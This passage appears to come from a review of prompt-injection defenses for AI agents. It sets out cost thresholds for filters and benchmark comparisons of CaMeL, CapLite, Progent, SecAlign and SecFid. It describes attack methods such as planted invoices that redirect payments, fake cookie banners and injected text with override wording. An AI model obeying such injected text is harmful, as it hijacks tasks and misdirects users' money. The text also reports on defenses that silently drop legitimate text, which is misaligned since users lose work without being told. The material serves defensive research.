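The breach probability also describes prompt injection poorly. It depends only on the balance between deployment and defense, and equals 1 for a firm with no defense. A firm that attackers ignore therefore has the same breach probability as one they target every day, unless λ accounts for the difference. Choi's model shows how a better agent could make a company worse off, but a deployer can't use it to predict whether this will happen.

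### When to drop a suspicious passage

A filter on an agent's mailbox has to make a much narrower decision for every suspicious passage. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for this decision. In the paper's experiments, no model or defense combined high security with faithful handling of instruction-like text.

Let P be the probability that a passage is malicious. If the agent processes the passage, the expected cost is P × C_sec, where C_sec is the cost of letting a malicious passage through. If the filter drops it, the expected cost is (1 − P) × C_fid, where C_fid is the cost of losing a legitimate passage. Dropping it is cheaper when

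P × C_sec > (1 − P) × C_fid

Moving the terms with P to one side gives

P > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

Suppose that dropping a genuine passage from a supplier's email spoils a $5 task for the accounts assistant, and that letting a malicious passage through costs $5,000. The threshold is then 5 / 5,005, so the filter should drop any passage with more than about a 0.1% chance of being malicious.

Now suppose a translation service with no access to tools is working on a contract. If it leaves out a clause, fixing the omission costs $200. If it obeys an injected instruction, it produces a stray sentence that an editor removes for $10. The threshold is 200 / 210, or about 95%. If a passage is 50% likely to be malicious, the payment agent should drop it and the translation service should translate it. Hermon and colleagues prove that no fixed policy is right for every such pair of costs. A more capable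 model doesn't solve this, because the costs depend on the deployment.

For an agent, C_sec is usually smaller than the loss from a successful attack, because a passage that gets past the filter still has to hijack the model. If a successful attack costs $5,000 but the model obeys only 5% of the malicious passages it receives, C_sec is $250 and the threshold rises from 0.1% to about 2%. A company that installs a more resistant model should therefore loosen its filter. Otherwise, it will keep losing legitimate emails to prevent attacks that the model would mostly have resisted.

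The rule is the break-even test from the previous section applied to a single passage. It can also be written as

C_sec / C_fid > (1 − P) / P

P is hard to find because an alarm from a detector is weak evidence when injections are rare. If a detector is 75 times as likely to flag an injection as a harmless input, 89% of its alarms are correct when one input in ten is an injection. When one in 1,000 is an injection, only 7% of its alarms are correct, because there are far more harmless inputs to flag by mistake for each injection.

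When 7% of a detector's alarms are correct, dropping everything it flags is worthwhile only if C_sec is more than about 13 times C_fid. The accounts assistant is well above that threshold, even with the more resistant model, where the ratio is 50. The translation service is below it. If one input in 100,000 is an injection, the threshold for the same detector is about 1,300, so dropping flagged passages is not worthwhile for the assistant with the more resistant model either.

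These are shares of the texts an agent reads, not of its tasks. If an agent reads 20 emails and search results per task and meets one injection in every 1,000 tasks, one text in 20,000 contains an injection. This is why *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors at a false alarm rate of 1%. Even that rate may be too high for an agent, because if false alarms are independent, it interrupts about 18% of tasks with 20 texts each.

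A detector's false alarm rate also depends on the type of text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that a detector with an almost perfect score on ordinary test data flagged about a third of harmless, security-related texts from public sources. They selected these texts to provoke false alarms, so the rate on ordinary business mail is probably lower. But on any type of text where a detector flags a third of harmless passages, it can be at most three times as likely to flag an injection as a harmless one, so its alarms provide very little information about P.

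Many detectors also produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like an estimate of P. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether such scores can be used that way. Three publicly released detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the kind of attack. On the attacks they missed, their scores implied on average a 99% to 100% probability that the text was safe. A deployer who uses these scores as P will let such attacks through under almost any threshold. To get a usable P, the deployer would have to measure how often texts in its own traffic with a given score turn out to be malicious, which requires enough confirmed attacks.

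Filters also have more than two options. Hermon and colleagues mention asking the user, testing the action in a sandbox, keeping the text but removing its authority, and human review, which is worthwhile when the expected loss from an action exceeds the cost of checking it. Each option adds delay, takes effort or leaves some risk, so the best choice still varies between deployments.

### Finding and repairing weaknesses before attackers do

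Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model an attacker who responds to the defense, which neither Choi nor Hermon and colleagues do. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing their own. Majumdar and Chavan's defender invests in finding and repairing weaknesses faster. Ebel and Mitra's model has the same structure, but its defender invests in lowering the chance that each attempt succeeds.

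Before introducing the attacker's choice, they ask when continual testing is enough to protect a system. They give three conditions:

- In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least some fixed chance, ε, of being found.
- The defender repairs every weakness found before the next round.
- Later updates never undo earlier repairs.

If there are N possible attacks and these conditions hold, the defender eventually stops all of them. The chance that any still work after t rounds is at most N × (1 − ε)^t. With 10,000 attacks and an ε of 1%, about 1,375 rounds, or nearly four years at one round a day, are enough to be 99% sure that none remain.

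A defender finishes much sooner when each repair stops many attacks. Suppose the defender tries one of the 10,000 attacks at random in each round. If each repair stops only the attack just found, stopping them all takes about 97,900 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 100 equal families and each repair stops a whole family, it takes about 520. Blocking one more suspicious phrase is a narrow repair. An example of a broad repair is a rule that the assistant can pay only accounts already on file. This rule stops every injection that supplies a new account number, but it also stops the first payment to every new supplier.

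The guarantee is weaker if the set of possible attacks keeps growing, for example when agents read longer documents or gain new tools. The defender then eventually stops any particular attack, but there may always be another that works. Prompt injection is closer to this case, because attackers can rephrase injections without limit. The third condition is doubtful too, since further training can undo a model's earlier safety training.

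Majumdar and Chavan then turn to deterrence. The attacker and the defender race to find a weakness. If the defender finds it first, the attacker gets nothing. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker profits from it until the defender repairs the damage. The attacker decides how much effort to put into searching after seeing how fast the defender is, and will not search at all if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's gain per unit of time × search productivity) / cost of search

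When search effort is very small, each unit of it adds about the search productivity divided by the discovery rate to the probability of winning the race. A win is worth the gain per unit of time divided by the repair rate, because faster repair leaves less time to profit. If the product of these two fractions is no more than the cost of a unit of effort, searching is unprofitable.

In the paper's numerical example, the attacker gains 4 per unit of time, and search productivity and search cost are both 1, so the defender's discovery and repair rates must have a product of 4 to deter the attacker. Both rates start at 1, and the defender loses 8 per unit of time during a compromise. If the defender buys no more of either, the attacker succeeds half the time and the expected loss is 4. An extra unit of discovery costs 1.5 and an extra unit of repair costs 2, so the cheapest way to deter the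 attacker costs about 3.4. But the defender does better by spending 1.4, mostly on faster repair. The attacker then succeeds one time in three and the expected loss falls to about 1.6, which brings the total cost, including the spending, to 3.0. Deterrence would be the best choice if an extra unit of discovery cost 1 or less.

In Ebel and Mitra's example, moderate spending was the worst of the three choices, because the attacker made up for it with more attempts. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker may also search harder at first, but better discovery or repair never increases the chance of a compromise. The value of moderate spending therefore depends on how strongly attackers respond to it. Neither example uses data on real attackers, and Majumdar and Chavan describe their numbers as illustrative.

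Two of the assumptions fit some injections better than others. The first is that the attacker's gain builds up over time, as it would if a hijacked assistant kept forwarding confidential emails. A fraudster who redirects a payment gets the money at once, so repairing the weakness the next day prevents a second theft but may not recover the first payment. The second is that searching for weaknesses costs the attacker something. If searching costs a tenth as much as in the example, the threshold rises from 4 to 40, and a defender with equal discovery and repair rates needs each rate to be about 6.3 instead of 2.

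The model assumes that repairs never interfere with legitimate work, which is its most important limitation for a deployer worried about task utility. The defender pays for testing and repair, but not for the genuine supplier emails that a new filter rule blocks. Majumdar and Chavan leave limits on this harm to future work, but they suggest keeping a list of known attacks that every new version of a filter must block and a second list of harmless texts that it must let through. If the wholesaler put a few hundred genuine supplier emails on the second list, it would notice when a repair started to block similar ones.

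### The values that theory cannot supply

A deployer cannot get the value of U from any of these models. In Choi's model, the firm loses no output when it restricts an agent, and in Majumdar and Chavan's, the defender loses no output when it repairs an agent. Hermon and colleagues' model assigns a penalty to each lost passage, but the number of lost passages depends on the filter and on what suppliers write.

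Both *U* and *a* therefore have to come from tests. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the attacker keeps searching for as long as it is profitable, so a test that uses a fixed list of old attacks can give a value of *a* that is lower than it would be against someone with money to gain.

Because tests cannot supply q or L, estimates of q have to come from the traffic deployed agents receive, and estimates of L from records of what successful attacks have cost.

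## Benchmark experiments on the tasks lost to isolation and schema restrictions

Researchers measure how much a defense reduces an agent's utility by giving the agent the same tasks with and without the defense. Most use AgentDojo, the test suite that the usual definitions of U and a come from.

### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks for four simulated settings: 40 for an office workspace, 21 for the messaging service Slack, 20 for travel booking and 16 for banking. In one banking task, the agent must pay a bill stored in a text file. After each run, a short program compares the simulated accounts, mailboxes and files with their earlier state, checks the agent's answer, and marks the task as passed or failed. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.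 Benign utility is the share of the 97 tasks that pass when nobody is attacking.

To test attacks, AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. One such goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. AgentDojo plants the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read while doing the user's task. The original version has 629 pairs. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker succeeds, and utility under attack is the share in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. An agent that stops as soon as it encounters an injection scores zero on both.

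Averaging over pairs changes the weight of each task. Banking supplies 16% of the tasks but 23% of the pairs, because it has nine attacker goals. Utility under attack can therefore be higher than benign utility even if attacks never help the agent.

The suite is also small. If an agent passes 60% of 97 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Testing two versions of an agent on the same tasks narrows the margin for the difference between them, but a one-point difference is still only one task.

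### How CaMeL pays a bill

Later defenses are often compared with CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL separates a privileged planner from a quarantined model with no tools, as in the isolation design described earlier, and also labels every value the agent handles with its origin.

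Suppose the clerk types "Pay this week's bill from Harlow Packaging". The planner receives this request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python, something like this:

```
email    = find_email("Harlow Packaging", "this week")
bill     = ask_reader("Find the invoice number and amount", email, Bill)
supplier = look_up_supplier("Harlow Packaging")
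pay(supplier.account, bill.amount, bill.number)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The first line fetches the email and stores it without passing it back to the planner. The second gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return an amount and an invoice number in a fixed form called "Bill". The third takes the account number from the company's own records. The interpreter labels each of these values with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before making the payment in the last line, it runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

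A hidden instruction in the invoice to pay a different account doesn't change the program, because the planner never receives the instruction. The injection can still make the quarantined model return the wrong amount, and only the policy can stop the program from paying it. One of the sample policies in *CaMeLoT* forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text, so the program above fails because it takes the amount from the email. If the policy checked only the recipient, an attacker could inflate the amount. If the program took the amount from the purchase order instead, it could pay only the bills that match an order exactly. The number of bills the assistant can pay therefore depends on both the policy and the isolation.

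CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, so a forbidden payment may stop a task after most of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. If some path through the program would break a rule, their software describes that path to the planner, which tries again. The task can then still be completed if a permissible plan exists. However, the check simplifies loops, so it rejects some safe programs.

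### Tasks whose next step depends on a document

CaMeL's programs can contain loops and conditions, so they can respond to any document content that the planner anticipated. For example, the clerk may want to hold any bill where the supplier has promised a credit note. The simpler isolation design described earlier cannot do this, but a CaMeL program can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about each email and skip the bills that get a "yes". An attacker could reverse one of these answers, which would delay or release a payment but not redirect it.

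The task fails when a document reveals a step that the planner had no reason to expect. For example, Harlow's email might say that its invoices are now on a web portal and that a login code will arrive in a second email. The planner wrote its program before the agent opened the first email, so the program doesn't include visiting the portal.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. The paper introduces a benchmark, also called AgentDyn, in which all 60 tasks require this. The tasks cover shopping, the code-hosting site GitHub and daily life. Each includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must follow to finish, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. The tasks are also longer, averaging 7.1 steps across 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps across 1.4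 in AgentDojo.

CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Without a defense, GPT-4o completed 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded, but that means little when the agent completes no tasks. Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that nobody could plan in full beforehand, so the 0% is not an estimate for ordinary work. A deployer can use it as the value of U for the part of its own work that can't be fully planned in advance.

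### Less rigid alternatives

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, and CaMeL is the most developed form of one of them. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They differ in how much the agent can still do.

An action selector turns a request into one of a fixed list of operations and never reads the results. It could open Harlow's record for the clerk but could not pay a bill from an email. Under plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of tool calls in advance but fills in the details from what it reads, so it could pay the bill, though an injection could change the amount. Map-reduce sends each document to a separate model that can return only a restricted answer. In one of the paper's examples, each model checks whether its file is an invoice, and a later step emails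 the invoices to the accounts department. An injection can at most get its file classified as an invoice, which the attacker could also do by sending an invoice.

The dual-model pattern is the isolation design described earlier. Code-then-execute, which CaMeL follows, adds a full program to that design. The sixth pattern removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply, which helps mainly against direct injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with ten case studies rather than benchmark scores.

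Other systems let the agent choose its steps as it goes and restrict individual tool calls. In *Progent* (2025), software checks every call against a privilege policy, which might allow payments only to one named supplier. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and updates it during the task. The agent may always use harmless tools that only read information.

*IPIGuard* (2025) has the agent draw up a graph of tool calls before it reads any results, with arrows showing which calls need the results of others. The agent can later fill in missing details and add some look-ups, but text it reads cannot make it add a payment. DRIFT also starts from a planned sequence of calls and a checklist of their arguments, but a separate validator can approve departures from the plan.

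This flexibility helps on AgentDyn, but with GPT-4o, DRIFT completed only 30% of the tasks and Progent 7%, compared with 53% for the undefended agent. Li and colleagues found that Progent's mistakes about which of the many tools to allow built up over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT still depended too much on its first plan. Two detectors that scan tool results for injections did as badly as the rigid plans. With GPT-4o, the agent completed no tasks with one and 10% with the other, because the detectors treated helpful instructions as attacks.

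### CapLite's comparison on 15 models

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran the broadest head-to-head test of these systems in *CapLite*. They tested CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard, DRIFT and their own design, CapLite, on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models. Thirteen of the models are small (1.7 to 12 billion parameters), and the other two have 32 and 35 billion. In each run, the same model did all the work that a defense assigns to a language model, including writing CaMeL's programs and Progent's policies.

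Xu and colleagues start from the premise that these defenses are only as good as what the model writes. CapLite therefore leaves the security decisions to fixed code. A planner receives only the user's request and commits to a list of actions that change something, such as payments. A second component may then look things up, but it cannot add to that list. The code then checks that the user's request contains every value that determines whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a web address. If a value is missing, CapLite asks the user to confirm it.

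This rule severely restricts the accounts assistant. CapLite can carry out "Pay $412.50 to account 20447100" on its own, but "Pay Harlow's bill" requires confirmation of both the account and the amount.

The table gives averages over the 15 models. The attack is a standard message that presents the attacker's instructions as important, with one attempt per pair. The number of successes is out of 13,935.

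| Defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 3.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 0.1% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 0% | 17,100 |

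The ranking by utility is almost the reverse of the ranking by security, and stronger defenses lose more utility for each point they take off the attack success rate. Progent lowers the attack success rate by 11.8 points and benign utility by 15.6. Compared with Progent, CaMeL lowers the attack success rate by only another 4.7 points and benign utility by another 18.9. CaMeL also uses more than three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which raises the running cost c. CapLite is the exception, since it does better than CaMeL on all five measures.

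When a model writes a policy that is too loose, attacks get through. Progent let some through on 14 of the 15 models, IPIGuard on 13 and DRIFT on 11. On the other four, DRIFT let none through because the models did so little, completing less than 10% of the attacked tasks. Progent's policies were also often too strict, blocking between 25% and 77% of the changes that agents tried to make under attack, depending on the model.

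When a model writes a faulty program for CaMeL, the program does not run and the task fails. On 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of tasks ended without a working program, even after up to ten repair attempts. Granite-4.2-8B, from IBM, failed this way on 68% of tasks. Much of CaMeL's low score here therefore comes from small models that cannot write the required code, and a deployer with a stronger model would lose fewer tasks this way. Xu and colleagues found no significant relation between capability and these failures across their 15 models, but none of those models is close to the best now available.

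CapLite failed 1,046 benign tasks. In 43% of them, the planner had committed to the wrong actions or left some out. In 38%, nothing blocked the agent, but it still got the task wrong. Tool errors caused 11% of the failures, and requests for confirmation, which count as failures in the test, made up only 8%.

Xu and colleagues removed the final check on values for eight of the models to separate the utility lost to this security rule from the utility lost to the design around it. Without the check, benign utility rose from 25.6% to 31.2%, and 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. Undefended agents reached 47.2%. The check therefore accounts for about a quarter of the lost utility on these models, and most of the rest comes from asking a small model to plan a whole task in advance.

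Another attack in the study closely resembles invoice fraud. The attacker plants a record that matches the user's description of the real one, as if a fraudster sent the wholesaler a second "Harlow October invoice". The attack succeeded in 49 of 104 cases against undefended agents, 43 against IPIGuard, 32 against Progent, 2 against CaMeL and none against CapLite. Xu and colleagues considered letting CapLite accept a record whose description matches the request. They rejected the idea after 23 of 103 attacks succeeded against this version, while utility changed by no more than about 3 points on any model.

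Xu and colleagues designed one of the five defenses they compared and adapted the other four to small models, which the original developers had not designed them for. They kept the original algorithms and prompts, and their repair to DRIFT's software worked in DRIFT's favor. The comparison is good evidence about small open models running simple office tasks, but much weaker evidence about an agent built on a leading commercial model.

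### Defenses that seem to cost nothing

Some defended agents complete at least as many AgentDojo tasks as the undefended agent. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such defense, built around schema restriction. The main agent starts a worker agent, which reads an email, makes any further tool calls it needs and returns an answer that must fit a declared schema. The main agent never reads the email, but it can choose its next step after each answer, which a CaMeL program cannot do. A separate component checks the workers' more consequential calls.

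AgentSys completed 64.4% of benign tasks, compared with 63.5% for the undefended agent, and 0.8% of attacks against it succeeded. Keeping the text away from the main agent alone lowered the attack success rate to 2.2%. Wen and colleagues attribute the preserved utility to shorter contexts, because an agent makes more mistakes when it keeps every email and search result in its context throughout a long task. An undefended agent's utility fell from 44% on short tasks to 19% on long ones.

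The gain of 0.8 points is less than one task in 97, so it is better read as no measurable loss. Avoiding a loss is also easy on AgentDojo, because few of its tasks depend on the kind of supplier's note that a schema leaves out.

An experiment on both benchmarks shows how much this matters. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, changed how a model distributes its attention. At each step, a language model's many attention heads decide how much weight to give each earlier token. Shilov and colleagues mark every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the conversation's formatting, and train a gate for each head and each kind of text. The attention a head pays to token j becomes

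σ(g_j) × e^(s_j) / Σ_k σ(g_k) × e^(s_k)

where s is the head's ordinary attention score for a token, g is the trained value for that kind of text, and σ converts g to a number between 0 and 1. If a head would have divided its attention equally between the clerk's request and an email, and its gates are 1 for the request and 0.1 for the email, the request now receives 1/1.1, or 91%. Other heads can keep reading the email, so the model can still extract the amount. For Llama-3.3-70B, the method trains only 46,080 numbers.

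The table compares this model without the gates, the same model with the gates, and SecAlign, a version that other researchers fine-tuned to follow the user's instructions instead of injected ones.

| Version of Llama-3.3-70B | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 53.7% | 23.1% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
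| Attention gates | 58.5% | 0.9% | 18.3% | 1.4% |
| SecAlign | 67.0% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 5.4% |

With the gates, the model gains 4.8 points of utility on AgentDojo and loses 15.4 on AgentDyn, probably because AgentDyn requires agents to follow helpful instructions in the material they read, and the gates suppress attention to all instructions there. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that some legitimate tasks depend on outside instructions, and say their method is for material that the user wants treated purely as data. A developer who tested the gates only on AgentDojo would have concluded that they don't reduce utility.

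SecAlign gains utility on both benchmarks but loses it on other tasks. When Shilov and colleagues gave it exam questions preceded by five worked examples, its score on one standard test fell from 56% to 16%, and it often answered one of the examples instead of the question. In conversations with several separate requests, it sometimes continued responding to an earlier request. The model with gates stayed close to the original model in both tests.

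### Isolation when the agent uses a screen

CaMeL depends on tools with clear meanings, such as "pay" or "find email". Many companies use software that has no such interface, so their agents work from screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. Its planner never receives a screenshot, so it has to write a program that covers every situation the agent might meet, with instructions such as "if a cookie banner is open, close it". A separate vision model looks at the screen and answers the program's queries.

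These programs average 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. About half of each program consists of fallback steps that the agent never needs. Weaker planners left out necessary fallbacks. On a subset of 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best of nine leading models, writing successful programs for 12.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance. They measured this on the 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had completed, counting a task as passed if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the isolated agent completed 28%. The 28% figure is more relevant to a company, which usually can't tell which of five attempts at a payment was right.

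Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) found a larger loss when they ran the adapted CaMeL themselves in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, the adapted CaMeL completed 8% of a sample of 36 ordinary computer tasks, while an undefended agent completed 58%. On a second set of 99 tasks, CaMeL completed 19% and the undefended agent completed 92%.

Their own design recovers some of this loss. It shows the planner the parts of the screen that only the site's operator can change, such as menus and buttons, and masks the rest. It can also turn an untrusted value into a trusted one through a process called endorsement. A component that has not seen the value works out from trusted sources what it should be, or lists the acceptable possibilities, and ordinary code checks for a match. In the wholesaler's case, a supplier name in an email could become trusted if it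 matched an entry in the company's register. An attacker could make this check fail but could not use it to introduce a new payee.

With endorsement, the agent completed 39% of the first set of tasks and 49% of the second. On 65 tasks where an attacker's instruction was disguised as a necessary step, the agent completed 82% with endorsement, compared with 28% for CaMeL and 98% for the undefended agent. No attack succeeded against either defense, while 38% succeeded against the undefended agent. On tasks it completed, the design used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Prompt caching, which avoids reprocessing the same instructions at every step, lowered the overhead to 4.2 times.

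Seip and colleagues say that many of the remaining failures involve information that no trusted source can confirm. If a user asks for a second-hand laptop in a certain condition, the seller's description may be the only source that states the condition. A new supplier's bank details raise the same problem for the accounts assistant.

Isolation also protects an agent less when it works through a screen. Foerster and colleagues drew a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement, and the vision model directed the agent to click on it, which took the agent to the attacker's site. The attack adds no step to the program but misuses an existing one. CaMeL's policies might have caught it, but they are hard to apply to screens because a click at a given point has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

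### Why estimates for the same design differ

Part of the variation in reported losses comes from how the scores are averaged. *DRIFT* (2025) reports a loss of 6.3 points of benign utility on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, from 63.6% to 57.3%. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, tested DRIFT with the same model and measured a loss of 10.3 points, from 70.1% to 59.8%. *DRIFT* gives each of the four settings equal weight, however many tasks it contains. Counted task by task, passes fall from 66 to 56 in *DRIFT* and from 68 to 58 in *SecureClaw*, a loss of ten tasks in each. In *DRIFT*'s results, all ten are workspace tasks, and banking, Slack and travel show no change.

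The underlying model makes a much larger difference. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, IPIGuard lowered benign utility by 6 points with Gemma-4-12B and by 55 points with Qwen3.5-9B, although Qwen was the better agent without a defense. CaMeL lowered it by 28 and 62 points, respectively. *DRIFT* also reported losses with three models and a small gain with GPT-4o. A published figure for one model is therefore a poor guide to the loss with another, even one of similar size.

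The task mix matters as much. With GPT-4o, DRIFT causes no clear loss of utility on AgentDojo but a 23-point loss on AgentDyn. If a share s of a company's tasks resembles AgentDyn's and the rest resembles AgentDojo's, the expected loss is roughly s × 23 points. That is about 2 points if one task in ten requires a change of plan, and about 12 if half do.

Results also depend on how researchers set up the test. Two teams ran Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDyn with and without SecAlign. Li and colleagues found that SecAlign raised benign utility from 10% to 55%, while Shilov and colleagues found an increase from 34% to 42%. The gap between the two undefended results is larger than the effect of many defenses, and it probably comes from differences in how the teams' software presented tools and tool outputs to the model.

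Results for policy systems also depend on who writes the policy. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, small models wrote Progent's policies and 4.9% of attacks succeeded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent with policies written by people, and no attacks succeeded. Utility under attack was 60% in banking and 89% in the workspace. The experiments used different models, so the policies may not account for all of the improvement. Writing policies by hand is realistic for an assistant that only pays bills, but much less so for a general-purpose agent.

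### What the tasks leave out

Benchmarks count every task equally. In AgentDojo, a task that asks how many appointments the user has today counts as much as one that pays a bill. A deployer cares about the total value of the tasks completed, and a defense that blocks a few valuable tasks can lose more value than one that blocks many trivial ones. A task can also be marked as passed even though the agent dropped a supplier's note without telling the user.

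Benchmarks count a request for confirmation as a failure. Xu and colleagues left every such request unanswered, and Li and colleagues instructed agents never to ask. In a real office the clerk would answer, and at the 17 cents per approval calculated earlier, a confirmed payment would keep most of its $5 value, whereas the benchmark records a loss of the full $5. These scores therefore overstate how much utility is lost to defenses that ask for confirmation. The overstatement is small for CapLite on AgentDojo, where such requests caused only 8% of its failures, but an accounts assistant under the same rule would need confirmation for nearly every payment.

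AgentDojo's simulated companies also lack some of the records a real company keeps. The wholesaler has a register of suppliers, purchase orders and years of past payments, and a defense could check an invoice against all of them. The results for endorsement suggest that such checks could recover many of the tasks lost to strict isolation.

Most of these comparisons use models that are small or more than a year old. Stronger models should write better programs for designs like CaMeL, as the differences between planners in Foerster and colleagues' experiments suggest. They will not help when the necessary information appears only after the program is complete. Stronger models may also need less protection. When Seip and colleagues tried ten of their harder attacks on Claude Opus 5 with its standard safeguards, none succeeded, and the agent completed all ten legitimate tasks. Ten cases are too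 few to establish a low attack success rate, but a defense that lowers utility by 20 points is harder to justify if the agent already resists most attacks.

The wholesaler could learn more from its own records than from any of these averages. It could estimate s for its own work by reviewing 200 past requests and counting those where the clerk read something in an email and then did something the request had not mentioned. If it found 12, its work would be close to AgentDojo, where even a rigid plan can handle most tasks. If it found 80, a defense that fixes the whole plan in advance would fail on about 40% of the work, whatever its published score.

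## Costs that task completion scores miss

A defended agent can pass an AgentDojo task even if it leaves out a sentence of a supplier's email or takes three times as long as it did without the defense. Both make the agent less useful to the deployer, so any comparison of configurations has to include them.

### How SecFid detects dropped text

A model can avoid obeying an injection by processing the injected text as data or by leaving it out. Attack tests count both as successes for the defense. Hermon and colleagues built SecFid, a benchmark in which the two behaviors produce different outputs.

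One SecFid task asks for the universities named in a passage about a joint grant between the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Iowa. If the injected text were a command to reply with the word "injected", a model that dropped it and a model that read it as data would give the same answer, listing those two universities. SecFid instead inserts the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys it answers "California", one that drops it lists two universities, and one that processes it as data lists three.

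The 1,168 items are split about evenly between extraction, counting, translation and editing. A third of the inserted questions are plain, and the rest include attack wording such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". Security is the share of items in which the model does not answer the inserted question, and fidelity is the share in which it does not drop the question.

Hermon and colleagues tested 48 configurations: 15 models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, and eight defended versions of open models. The table shows some of them. SecAlign is the fine-tuned defense from the attention-gate comparison, and DefensiveTokens adds five specially trained tokens before the input.

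| Configuration | Security | Fidelity | Text processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.0% | 83.2% | 59.9% |
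| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 94.9% | 84.6% | 75.2% |

The configuration with the highest fidelity obeyed more than half of the injected questions, and the most secure ones dropped more than a quarter of them. The fidelity score overstates fidelity because it counts every output that didn't drop the text, including hijacked and incoherent ones. The last column is closer to what a deployer wants, and by that measure SecAlign improved both Llama models because they obeyed so many of the questions before the defense.

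SecAlign and DefensiveTokens have almost the same security, but DefensiveTokens drops more text. Of the 574 questions that the undefended 8B model obeyed, SecAlign processed 54% faithfully and dropped 37%, while DefensiveTokens processed 27% and dropped 60%. Dropping a passage is better than obeying it when the passage is an attack, so the 594 questions that the undefended model did not obey are a better measure of harm to ordinary work. The published figures imply that SecAlign dropped about 16% of these and DefensiveTokens about 47%, a difference that an attack test would not measure. The undefended model dropped at most 15%.

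The losses also depend on the task and the question's wording. The 8B model with SecAlign dropped 12% of the inserted questions when the task was counting and 54% when it was editing. Across all configurations, models dropped 11% of plain questions and 28% of those that included an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. Most supplier emails resemble the plain questions, but one that begins "please ignore our previous invoice" resembles the kind that models dropped more often.

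Hermon and colleagues then trained the 8B SecAlign model further on pairs of answers that taught it to prefer processing the text to dropping it, and dropping it to obeying it. The pairs came only from counting, extraction and translation. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that fidelity on the editing items rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, while security went from 98.9% to 99.3%. Much of the loss of fidelity therefore resulted from what the developers had rewarded and was not necessary for security, though this is only one small model.

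The main limit of SecFid is that Hermon and colleagues wrote its injected questions in advance and did not revise them after seeing how a model or defense responded. A security score of 99.3% is therefore weak evidence of security against an attacker who keeps rewriting the injection. The retrained model may be especially vulnerable to such an attacker because it is now more sensitive to instruction-like text.

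### Silent omission by agents with tools

Hermon and colleagues also adapted 252 scenarios in which an agent calls a tool and finds the injected text in the result. The tasks include copying a paragraph exactly, extracting file names and composing messages. They recorded how often the text disappeared without the agent acknowledging it.

| Model | Security | Fidelity | Silent omissions (of 252) |
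|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 53.2% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 67.1% | 1 |
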